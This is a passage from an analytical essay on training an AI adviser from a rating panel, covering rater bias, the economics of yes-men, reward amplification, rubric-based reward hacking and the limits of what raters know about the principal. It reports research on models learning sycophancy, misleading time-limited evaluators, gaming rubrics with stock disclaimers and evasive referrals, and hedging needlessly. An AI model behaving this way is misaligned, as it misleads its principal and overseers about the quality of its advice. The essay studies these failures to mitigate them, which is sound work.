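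Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The model's input didn't include which criterion each rater had used, but this gap was detectable from its estimates. In one version, the text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores in the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone.

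They then ranked answers by the low end of each answer's estimated range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best of the new versions did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

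This is a good result for safety, where one group's strong objection often means that something is wrong. It could backfire for political advice, because using the bottom of the range is much like using the lowest-score rule and would favour the hedged answer. The estimated range would be better used to flag divisive answers so that somebody can find out why raters split over them.

### What a diverse panel changes

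When raters differ in their values, the make-up of the panel can decide the result. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who split 49% to 48% between keeping privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups and treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Panels drawn mostly from one group or the other would give clear but opposite verdicts. A balanced panel would reflect the country more accurately, but it would split almost evenly and so wouldn't help in choosing between two answers.

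Similar differences show up in ratings of AI systems. PRISM gathered the views of 1,500 people from 75 countries, and Chua and colleagues cite it as showing that what people want from these systems is subjective and depends on context. They also cite a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that the raters' demographic mix can change how the trained model behaves. The rating scale and the way developers handle disagreement can also change it. A varied panel therefore makes a practical difference, but a smaller one if the developer reduces its ratings to a single winner.

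Chua and colleagues tested how much is lost by picking a single best answer. Twenty Malaysians from varied backgrounds judged AI answers to questions about local life, with three people marking each of three answers per question as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 questions (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority, so picking one winner would have discarded at least one acceptable answer.

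The 79% is less striking than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure shows that these raters were fairly easy to satisfy. It can't show that the discarded answers had solid support from some part of Malaysian society, although participants' written reasons suggest that a few did. One of the paper's examples is the date of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

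Forced choices can exaggerate disagreement, because two panellists who pick different answers might both have been content with either. Asking panellists whether each answer would be acceptable advice, as well as which is better, would show how many of their disagreements are real conflicts.

### Dividing the questions

A panel with both experts and lay members should let the experts settle disagreements that depend on their expertise. For example, pollsters should decide whether a lead of a few points usually survives a campaign, even if forty lay raters disagree with them. If the pollsters disagree among themselves, they should exchange evidence and rate again, and the adviser should learn to express any remaining uncertainty.

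The pollsters' expertise doesn't give them any special authority over whether a government ought to serve its full term. A varied lay panel has a better claim, but it isn't obvious that it should decide either. The prime minister holds an elected office and will answer to voters for her choice. An adviser that had absorbed the panel's average view of early elections would quietly substitute that view for hers.

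On such questions, a panel would do better to rate how fairly an answer sets out the choice than to vote on which choice is right. Raters who want her to serve the full term and raters who don't could both approve of an answer that gives her chances of losing, describes each side's objections, and leaves the decision to her. Raters will sometimes disagree about fairness too, and people with strong views may see a balanced answer as hostile. To check for this, a developer could ask panellists which choice they favour and look for answers that both camps rate as fair.

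## Will the adviser learn to please the panel instead?

An adviser rated by a panel instead of the prime minister still has to please its raters. If the panel's judgement is consistently biased, training will push the adviser toward the same bias.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum. The paper concerns AI judges, but the sum fits human ones too:

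score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging the panel's ratings removes most of the noise but not the bias from the human raters' shared tastes, so an adviser can raise its score either by giving better advice or by appealing to those tastes. If training reinforces the appeal to taste instead of the quality of the advice, the adviser learns to please the panel, which is a form of what researchers call reward hacking.

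### The economics of yes-men

Economists studied a human version of this problem long before chatbots. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm rewards them based on the supervisor's subjective judgement of their work. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who needs to estimate a number. A worker can get a good estimate by working hard. The boss can check it only against a rough estimate of their own, so the boss pays more the closer the two figures are.

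Suppose the number is how many seats the prime minister's party would gain in an early election, and the worker is a political analyst. The boss's estimate is the true number plus an error, so the analyst earns most by reporting

best guess of the true number + best guess of the boss's error

If the analyst knows nothing about the boss's error, the analyst's best guess is that it is zero, and honest reporting is the best strategy. But suppose everyone in the office knows that the boss overestimates the gain from early elections by about ten seats. An analyst whose evidence points to a loss of five seats will then report a gain of five.

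A panel's random errors are fairly harmless because an adviser can't anticipate them, but it learns to copy the predictable ones, and the reward model is an excellent guide to these during training. According to Overcoming Bias, a boss in Prendergast's model should hide any opinion until the last possible moment and try to stop workers from comparing estimates. A panel can't hide its opinions, because its comparisons are the training data.

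Adding raters doesn't remove the incentive either. According to the post, a boss with several workers can also reward each one for agreeing with the others, but then workers gain by studying common opinion instead of the problem. An adviser that has to satisfy forty political scientists has a similar reason to learn what political scientists usually think.

This can happen without the adviser having a motive, because training makes answers that matched the panel's opinions more common. The analyst, by contrast, shades the figure on purpose.

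Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. The nearest equivalent for an AI adviser is low optimisation pressure, which reduces the influence of the panel's tastes but also wastes more of what the panel knows. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that firms can avoid this trade-off with a well-designed contract that gets a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. So basing rewards on someone's opinion doesn't always lead to conformity. But their result concerns an employer who can write the best possible contract, and votes for answer A or answer B are a much cruder tool.

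An adviser may pander even when it wants nearly the same thing as the people judging it. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal who can reject them all. The agent knows more about the projects and shares the principal's preferences, except that it gives no weight to the principal's gain from rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the principal, the agent leans towards projects that look better when recommended, even if both sides would be better off with another one. Similarly, if a panel could block advice, an adviser that gained from getting its advice through might recommend a respectable plan over a better one that sounds odd.

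### How training magnifies a shared taste

Shapira and colleagues' amplification theorem shows how far a taste like this can spread. Let g be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the answer's reward, and let β be the optimisation pressure. In the idealised version of training that they analyse,

share with the trait after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the answers the adviser would have given before training, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over those answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr), whether it caused the reward or only accompanied it.

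Shapira and colleagues use the theorem to study agreement with a user's false belief. But the proof works for any trait, so g can also mark answers that match the panel's shared view. They don't make this substitution, and their experiments don't test it.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where p is the share of answers with the trait before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for answers with and without it. Suppose half of the adviser's answers follow the professional consensus, and panellists prefer those answers 60% to 40%, which is a reward gap of 0.41. If the other answers have a reward of zero and β is 5, then m₀ is 1, m₁ is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and Z is their average, 4.3. The share of answers that follow the consensus then rises by 0.25 × 6.6 / 4.3, or 38 percentage points, to about 88%, other things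 being equal.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the adviser almost always or almost never shows the trait, so training has little variation to act on. If only 5% of answers had followed the consensus at the start, the same pressure would have raised the share to 29%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that an adviser that is already confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is largely safe from this kind of drift. This is somewhat reassuring for questions about electoral law, but much less so for whether to call an early election, where the adviser could plausibly go either way.

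The small size of a preference offers even less protection when a developer generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, because only the ranking matters. If four answers are otherwise equally good and half of all answers have a trait the panel prefers, the winner will have that trait 94% of the time, even if the preference is only 51% to 49%. Real answers differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect.

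Shapira and colleagues found that answers that agreed with the user scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions they tested, which suggests that such tilts are common. The rate was similar across question sets and reward model designs, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" They also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version that had only learned to imitate good answers. These figures measure how often reward models favour agreement with the user, not how often they favour the raters' shared opinions.

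### What panel-pleasing advice might look like

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem, found that training on rewards modelled on human judgement led time-limited evaluators to approve more answers without matching gains in correctness. Researchers have since identified some of the specific preferences that models pick up in training, and have begun to test remedies.

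Raters' best-documented preference is for polish: *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that they prefer longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) traced two such preferences from real raters into trained models, using 30,847 judgements by 227 people. Raters preferred the longer answer about 73% of the time when it was at least one and a half times as long as the other. The researchers trained models on these judgements with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A small model's answers grew by a third, from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a larger model's grew by 22%.

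Some of that extra length may have made the answers better. The raters also liked formatted answers about as much as long ones, yet training didn't clearly make formatting more common. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how far a particular preference will spread in practice.

Raters also have a "typicality bias", according to *Verbalized Sampling* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues: they consistently prefer familiar text to less typical text that is equally valid. The paper argues that even a perfect reward model would pass this bias on, and that the bias helps explain why trained models keep giving the same few answers. If the prime minister asks for her options, an adviser trained this way might list the two that every commentator has already discussed and omit a workable third.

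Expert panels may show the same bias by deferring to professional consensus, but that is conjecture. Zhang and colleagues studied which texts people find familiar, and a political scientist may well enjoy a familiar style and still reward an unfamiliar argument. Consensus is also often right, so an adviser who follows it is pleasing the panel only when it conflicts with the evidence in a particular case.

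There is somewhat more support for defensive caution. Instructing raters to reward humility may have made InstructGPT hedge on simple questions, which suggests that caution can come from what raters reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) points out that a model can satisfy a criterion asking for safety information by adding a stock disclaimer. It is unclear whether professional raters would reward caution for its own sake, perhaps because they imagine being blamed if the advice went wrong.

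Referral elsewhere is the most speculative way an adviser might learn to please the panel. "Consult your party's lawyers before deciding" is hard for any panellist to fault because it is never exactly wrong, and it is sometimes the best advice available. One way to tell a useful referral from an evasive one is to check whether the adviser explains what to ask the lawyers and how their answer should change the decision. A referral that explains neither gives the prime minister very little, but a hurried panel might still mark it as responsible.

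Pleasing the panel would be harder to spot than flattering the principal. The prime minister's hopes are usually visible in her question, so a tester can reword it to suggest the opposite hopes and see whether the advice reverses too. The panel's tastes don't appear in the question and could affect every answer in the same way, so rewording it would not reveal them. A developer would have to train two advisers on panels from different professions and compare them, which costs more and would still miss any taste the two professions share.

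### Varied panels

Mixing optimists and pessimists about early elections cancels their opposed biases, but not the preferences they share. If the government's supporters and opponents both prefer answers with a stock warning by 60% to 40%, the reward gap stays at 0.41 however the two groups are mixed.

Ferrara and colleagues proved a related result that is more discouraging, because it shows that the votes can't even reveal a shared taste. They give each rater k a bias θ_k towards answers with some trait. The log odds that rater k prefers answer A to answer B are then

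(r_A − r_B) + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)

where r is an answer's true quality and δ is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Now add 0.41 to the true quality of every answer with the trait, and subtract 0.41 from every rater's bias. The changes cancel, and every predicted vote stays the same. If all the panellists prefer answers with a warning, their votes fit a world in which warnings improve advice as well as one in which panellists simply like them.

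If raters judge enough of the same advice, a developer can use their votes to learn how they differ from each other. For example, the votes could show that one panellist likes warnings more than another does, but not whether either likes them too much.

Ferrara and colleagues also tested how much dissent helps, using 60 simulated raters in three equal groups. Each answer ended with a signed name, and the researchers biased the raters according to the gender and race that the first name suggested. All three groups favoured names that suggested a woman. Two groups favoured names that suggested a black person, while the third had the opposite preference, which partly cancelled the votes. Before training, the models used each kind of name about half the time. Afterwards, the smaller model chose names suggesting a woman 96% of the time and names suggesting a black person 99% of the time. Dissent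 from a third of the raters did not visibly restrain the model, because the panel as a whole still had a strong preference.

Their remedy is to estimate the raters' bias towards a named trait during training and keep it out of the adviser. This removed 81–95% of the shift with simulated raters and about half of the added length with real ones, with no measured loss of quality. But the method only works on traits that somebody has named. Somebody also has to choose how common the trait should be, because the votes don't determine the right level. By default, the method leaves the trait as common as it was before training. That is sensible for signatures but harder to defend for warnings about early elections, because nobody knows how often an untrained adviser should have given them.

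### Rotating panels

A developer could also keep changing the raters, so that the adviser can't learn to please one group. There seems to be no direct test with people, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with AI judges in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a cheap AI judge to reward answers that met written lists of criteria. At each step, they randomly ignored some of the criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, scored the models' answers to a separate set of questions. The table shows these scores for their largest model, as percentages.

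| Subject | Criteria ignored at each step | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Changing the criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by the end of training when training always used the full list of criteria, and 16.4 points when about half the criteria were left out each time.

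Ignoring criteria at random leaves the direction of training unchanged on average, but it adds noise, which is largest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation. If it is right, rotating raters should help against quirks that only a few of them have, but a taste that every rater shares would still earn a reward at every step.

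If three criteria require almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are missing only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes the requirement half the time, and this improved the results further. Similarly, replacing five political scientists with five others who have similar training may change little, so a rotation should sometimes replace the whole profession, for example with former ministers or campaign managers.

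### Explicit criteria

Written criteria give panellists less room to reward whatever they like, but the adviser can then learn to satisfy the criteria without improving its advice. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this problem with AI judges in medicine and science, and distinguished mistakes in applying the criteria from gaps in the criteria.

To measure mistakes, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share on which three stronger AI models all disagreed with it. With a weak training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake was to give credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. Better judges help, so a panel of experts with enough time should be harder to fool than a hurried lay panel.

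Better judges did not fully make up for gaps in the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare answers to the medical questions from before and after training. The models chose the trained version on 85.8% of questions when given the criteria, but chose the untrained version on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained version gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

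A likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than the many ways it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and all the judges were AI models. Still, people who write criteria for political advice would probably also focus on what to include. For example, "Mentions the risk of losing the majority" is an easy criterion to write, but an adviser can satisfy it with one sentence at the bottom of an enthusiastic memo.

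*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects like these before training. A human panel could similarly ask a few people to write bad advice that meets every criterion, then revise the criteria until they can't.

Criteria also let a developer see what the panel is rewarding, which an ordinary reward model hides inside a single score. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI model scored answers on each criterion and also ranked the answers overall, using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then inferred from the rankings how much weight each criterion carried. For one of their three models, Google's Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages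 it.

Because the weight was visible, they could change it. They asked models to rate a text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. Penalising sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including for written arguments, which they had left out of training. They also tried fixing the signs in advance, so that a good behaviour could never count against an answer, nor a bad one in its favour. They then used the data to set only how much each behaviour counted, and the results were similar.

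Fixed signs suit behaviour that is always bad, such as sycophancy, but not caution or respect for professional opinion, because good advice sometimes needs a lot of both. A developer who found that the panel gave a large positive weight to "follows the expert consensus" would learn something useful, but would still have to decide whether the weight was too large. Gaebler and colleagues also optimised their models only lightly, by training them to imitate the best answers from a fixed set. They leave open whether stronger optimisation would produce models that get around the criteria.

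### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement with false beliefs has an exact size. The smallest deduction that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the example of the professional consensus, m₁/m₀ is 1.5⁵ and β is 5, so λ is ln(1.5), or 0.41. The penalty equals the reward gap, and the share of answers that follow the consensus stays at 50%. It does nothing about whatever agreement was there before training.

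This penalty is hard to apply to a panel's shared view, because it should fall only on false beliefs and a panel can't identify which of its own shared beliefs are false. Penalizing every answer that agrees with the panel would produce a contrarian adviser, which would be worse than a conformist one whenever the panel was right.

Detecting agreement is hard even when the target is clear. Naveed and Fain found that their mildly and strongly sycophantic chatbots validated users at almost the same rate on a standard test, but the strongly sycophantic one was more likely to accept users' framing and to endorse both sides of a moral conflict. A detector that measured only validation would have barely distinguished the two. Training against such a detector could also teach the adviser to agree in ways that it misses, as Shapira and colleagues themselves warn.

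Developers can instead add comparisons in which an answer with the unwanted trait loses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this on reward models that had magnified small biases in their training data. Retraining on these comparisons reduced the average mismatch between the models' preferences and people's by 6.9%, a modest improvement. The method also can't correct a taste that people in general share, because it uses people's preferences as the standard.

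### Checks against known answers

Prendergast's problem arises because nobody learns more about the true number than the boss and the worker already know. Where the truth does become available, a developer can reward the adviser for matching it, and the panel's opinion no longer matters. For example, the developer can use historical records to check the adviser's estimate of how often a lead of a few points survived a six-week campaign. Forecasts of next month's polls are better still, because the adviser can't have memorised the result.

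Questions with known answers can also test the panel. Suppose panellists compare pairs of equally accurate answers, where only one answer in each pair repeats the conventional view. If they choose the conventional answer 60% of the time, their shared taste for it is worth 0.41 points of reward, which the developer can subtract. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a similar method, estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by raters known to be unbiased. For political advice, finding unbiased raters seems harder than finding questions with known answers.

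For advice that nobody can check, a developer could use a second judge, as Yang and colleagues did. A reserve panel with more time would periodically rate a sample of the adviser's answers, and its ratings would never enter training. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, both judges' scores rose until about step 240 of 600. After that, the training judge's scores kept rising while the stronger judge's fell, so a developer watching both would have known roughly when to stop. The reserve panel can only detect pandering to tastes it doesn't share, so its members should come from a different background than the training panel.

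These checks would still leave the prime minister's decision largely untested. An adviser could learn to be careful about poll leads, which somebody may look up, while still giving the panel the cautious, conventional view on whether two safe years in office are worth risking.

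## What can a panel not know about the principal's situation?

Panellists with good judgement can still mark down good advice, because the principal and the adviser may know things the panel doesn't. A prime minister may not have disclosed, for example, that her coalition partner plans to leave the government next month. Panellists may also not know her aims or how much risk she will accept. A leader who needs two more years to finish a pension reform should weigh an early election differently from one who can do nothing without a bigger majority.

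The principal's feelings are hard to judge from a written question, so panellists may not be able to tell whether a blunt answer would help her think or make her stop reading. They may also not have seen the AI's earlier advice. Suppose that in March the AI advised against calling an early election, and in May, after she complained that it was too gloomy, it advised calling one. The May answer might look sensible on its own, and only someone who had read both answers would suspect flattery.

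Recruiting more panellists won't help with any of this if they have all read the same page.

### A founder with a loan

Suppose the founder of a company can sell it now for $10 million or keep it, with a 60% chance that it will be worth $20 million and a 40% chance that it will be worthless. A panel that knows only this will favour keeping it, which is worth $12 million on average. But the founder has told the adviser that the company's bank may soon demand immediate repayment of a large loan, and that this cuts the chance of success to 30%. Keeping the company is then worth $6 million on average. The adviser rightly recommends selling, and the panel marks the advice down.

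The panel's reasoning was sound. Selling is better on average when the chance of success is below 50%, and the loan pushes the chance below that. A hidden fact that cut the chance from 60% to 55% would have done no harm, because holding would still have been worth $11 million, more than selling. A panel can miss many facts without harm, as long as they wouldn't change which answer is better.

Training makes the adviser repeat this kind of mistake. Suppose one founder in five has such a loan, and the panel never hears about the loans. It prefers holding in all five cases, so the reward model learns to give low scores to recommendations to sell. Under strong optimisation pressure, the adviser will then tell all five founders to hold, even the one who has mentioned the loan, because acting on that information lowered its reward during training. If the founders had rated the advice themselves,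 the one with the loan would at least have known about it.

Some conditional answers are less exposed to this problem. "Sell if you think the chance of success is below 50%, and hold if it is higher" is correct with or without the loan, and a panel can check it. But it leaves the hardest part, estimating the chance, to the founder. A panel that always preferred conditional answers would also train an adviser that never commits to a recommendation.

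### The same advice, judged with and without a profile

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a judge's verdict on advice changes when the judge learns who is receiving it. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, inspired by Reddit posts, that almost anyone might ask. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented people who might ask them. Each profile had 14 details, such as income and debt, and described someone of low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable person had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

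GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. OpenAI's o3 then scored the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile. The table shows the approximate scores.

| Vulnerability of the user | Judge without the profile | Judge with the profile, health | Judge with the profile, finance |
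|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The answers were identical, so the differences in score come entirely from what the judge knew about the user. For highly vulnerable users, seeing the profile lowered the score from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" with all three models and in both subjects. Without a profile, the judge seems to have scored the answers as if for an average person, which was too lenient for vulnerable users and sometimes a little too strict for secure ones.

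People usually reveal something about themselves when they ask for advice, but this may only partly solve the problem. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five details from the user's profile to each question and collected new answers. One set started with the details that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and the other with those that regular users of AI models said they would be most likely to mention. With more details, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than the score from a judge who had not seen the profile.

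Choosing the details by relevance worked no better than choosing them by what users would disclose, because the two lists were so similar. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five details for health questions and 3.75 for finance. So people seem willing to mention most of what professionals want to know, at least when a researcher asks. But five details still leave out much of a person's situation.

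The judge was an AI model throughout, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against those of human experts. They warn that the exact numbers depend on the model, the scale and the instructions. The size of the gap for a human panel is therefore unknown. It could be smaller, since a nurse who reads a question about fasting might think of patients with diabetes unprompted. Some of the gap could also be an artefact, if a long list of someone's troubles lowers the score whatever the answer says. Researchers could check this by including profiles whose troubles are unrelated to the question.

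The models that gave advice in the experiment knew no more than the judge without a profile, whose main error was to approve generic advice too readily. The founder's adviser, by contrast, knew more than the panel, which rejected advice that fitted the founder's situation. Kempermann and colleagues did not measure how often this kind of rejection happens.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a different setting, in which an automatic check missed what the user had asked for. AI agents carried out 74 computer tasks, such as booking a stay or sending an email, for users simulated by another AI model. The check scored the result against the original task, while the simulated user rated their satisfaction. In one case, an older user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending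 the offer, so the check marked the task as failed, but the user gave it 5 out of 5. Stops that the user had asked for accounted for about 11% of the cases that lost points.

The check also approved work that disappointed the user. When simulated users phrased the request in their own way and the agent met every requirement of the original task, 63% of them gave the top rating and 26% gave 3 or less. When the agent received the original wording instead, the figures were 84% and 10%. The study shows how a fixed standard can miss what a person wants, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this would happen with real people.

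### Aims and tolerance for risk

Even if the founder has no loan and the chance of success really is 60%, selling could still be the better choice. If the company is nearly everything the founder owns, the first $10 million would matter much more than the second. If the value of money to the founder rises with its square root, selling is worth √10, or 3.16, and holding is worth 0.6 × √20, or 2.68. The founder should then hold only if the chance of success is above 71%.

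An investor with shares in fifty start-ups would reasonably hold rather than sell, because the gains and losses would average out. A panel of such investors could know every fact about the company and still give a low rating to advice that is right for the founder.

The best evidence on how well people can guess someone else's aims comes from medicine. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors often turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no option is medically best, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. The prime minister's choice between two safe years and a possible bigger majority is similar.

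*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

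Later studies have found similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research that included scenarios about dementia or other cognitive impairment, and found a median accuracy of 71%. Results ranged from 33% to 100%, but both extremes come from small or unusual comparisons. The 100% figure comes from a study with only 14 pairs, in which some surrogates had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia.

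Even these modest percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, and 96% were right. But nearly all the patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who would have refused it. Across four scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was never higher than 0.18.

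*Surrogate Decision Making* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014) found the same weakness in 64 families in Switzerland. Relatives were right about 85% of the time in scenarios where most patients wanted treatment, 70% where most refused it, and only 60% where patients were divided. People seem able to predict a relative's choice fairly well when most people would choose the same thing. A panel would need to predict well even when people are divided, because leaders probably disagree about risking office as much as patients did in the divided scenarios.

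Frey and colleagues also tested whether relatives did better as a group. A surrogate chosen by the patient was right 68% of the time, a family discussion 71% and a family vote 72%, and these differences were too small to be reliable. But in the divided scenarios, only the groups did clearly better than chance, which is mildly encouraging for panels.

They also warn that a group can do worse than one of its members if that member has key information and doesn't share it. If one panellist knows about the founder's loan but keeps quiet because it is confidential, the others will outvote the only person who knows the right answer.

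People who know a patient well still get a third of the answers wrong, possibly because they can't fully set aside their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors come from differences in how much risk the surrogate and the patient would accept, even when the surrogate is trying to follow the patient's wishes. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 267 pairs in which surrogates could generally tell which values were important to the patient but underestimated how important 16 of the 24 were. A panellist might likewise know that the prime minister cares about her pension reform without realising that she would give up office for it.

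Strangers would presumably predict a person's wishes less accurately than relatives do, and professional training may not make up the difference. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler cite several studies in which doctors predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than surrogates did. Similarly, a political scientist may know very well how early elections tend to turn out without knowing how much this prime minister would mind losing one.

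The comparison with surrogates is limited because they had to predict a choice, whereas a panel has to judge advice. A good answer can set out what the prime minister would gain and lose and leave her to weigh it, so panellists don't always need to know her aims, though they do when the answer recommends something.

### Feelings

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well strangers can tell what a writer feels. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who labeled each post as neutral or chose the emotions it expressed from a list of 27. Six other people then read each post and tried to pick the same emotions. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

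Agreement between readers and authors, corrected for chance, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Readers were good at identifying the author's emotion when the text contained obvious wording, such as "happy" or "thank you", and bad at it when the text gave few clues. One author introduced a pet dove in a few cheerful words and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Many of the posts that readers misjudged came from Reddit discussions, and the researchers suspect that readers needed to see the rest of the conversation.

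Readers who resembled the author were slightly better at identifying the author's emotions. They averaged 0.30, compared with 0.28 for dissimilar readers, on a score from 0 to 1 that rewards correct choices and penalises wrong ones. Matching a panel to the prime minister's age, gender and race would therefore probably help little. Former party leaders might understand her better because they have faced similar decisions, but this study did not test the effect of shared experience.

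Missing context doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Five AI models saw the same posts, and their majority verdicts scored 0.40, compared with 0.32 for the majority verdicts of the similar readers. So the posts contained some clues that people overlooked. The answers from the people who wrote the posts may also not have been fully reliable. Some looked careless, and many writers had marked a post as neutral when its wording suggested otherwise.

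Mistakes about feelings matter less for advice than mistakes about facts, because the principal's feelings seldom change which decision is best. They do affect how an adviser should explain it. Panellists who wrongly think the prime minister is anxious may reward an answer that softens the danger of losing, when she would prefer to hear it plainly.

### Earlier advice and other people's conversations

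An adviser that remembers earlier conversations can know much more than a panel that sees only one. Kempermann and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude now have memory features, which their study did not cover. Suppose the adviser has already explained three times why the prime minister's lead could vanish. When she asks a fourth time, "Nothing has changed since last week, and I would still wait" may be the best reply. A panel that reads only this exchange will probably find the reply curt and poorly argued, and prefer one that repeats the full explanation.

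Giving the panel the whole conversation would help, but outsiders who read all of it may still see it differently from the person who took part. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had people chat with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 about either an emotional experience or a topic such as the piano, then rate how much they liked the conversation. Outsiders read 96 of the conversations, and three of them rated each one as if they had been the user.

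Users' and outsiders' ratings correlated at 0.35 for the informational conversations and only 0.14 for the emotional ones, which could easily be chance. For example, one user who had talked about an exciting move rated the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders rated it 3.67 on average.

Noise explains part of this, because the outsiders also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was below 0.25, where 1 is perfect. If one rater's reliability is 0.25, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three raters a reliability of 0.5. A perfectly reliable panel would then have had correlations with the users of about 0.49 and 0.20. These estimates are rough and could be too low, because the raters' agreement was below 0.25. They suggest that a larger panel would come closer to users' views, especially on informational conversations.

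Outsiders may do better when they don't have to imagine being the user. In the informational conversations, how much users liked the conversation correlated more strongly with outsiders' ratings of the chatbot's consistency (0.47) than with outsiders' ratings of how likeable the conversation was (0.35). With only 46 conversations, the difference may well be chance, but it fits the idea that panellists should report what they can see in the text.

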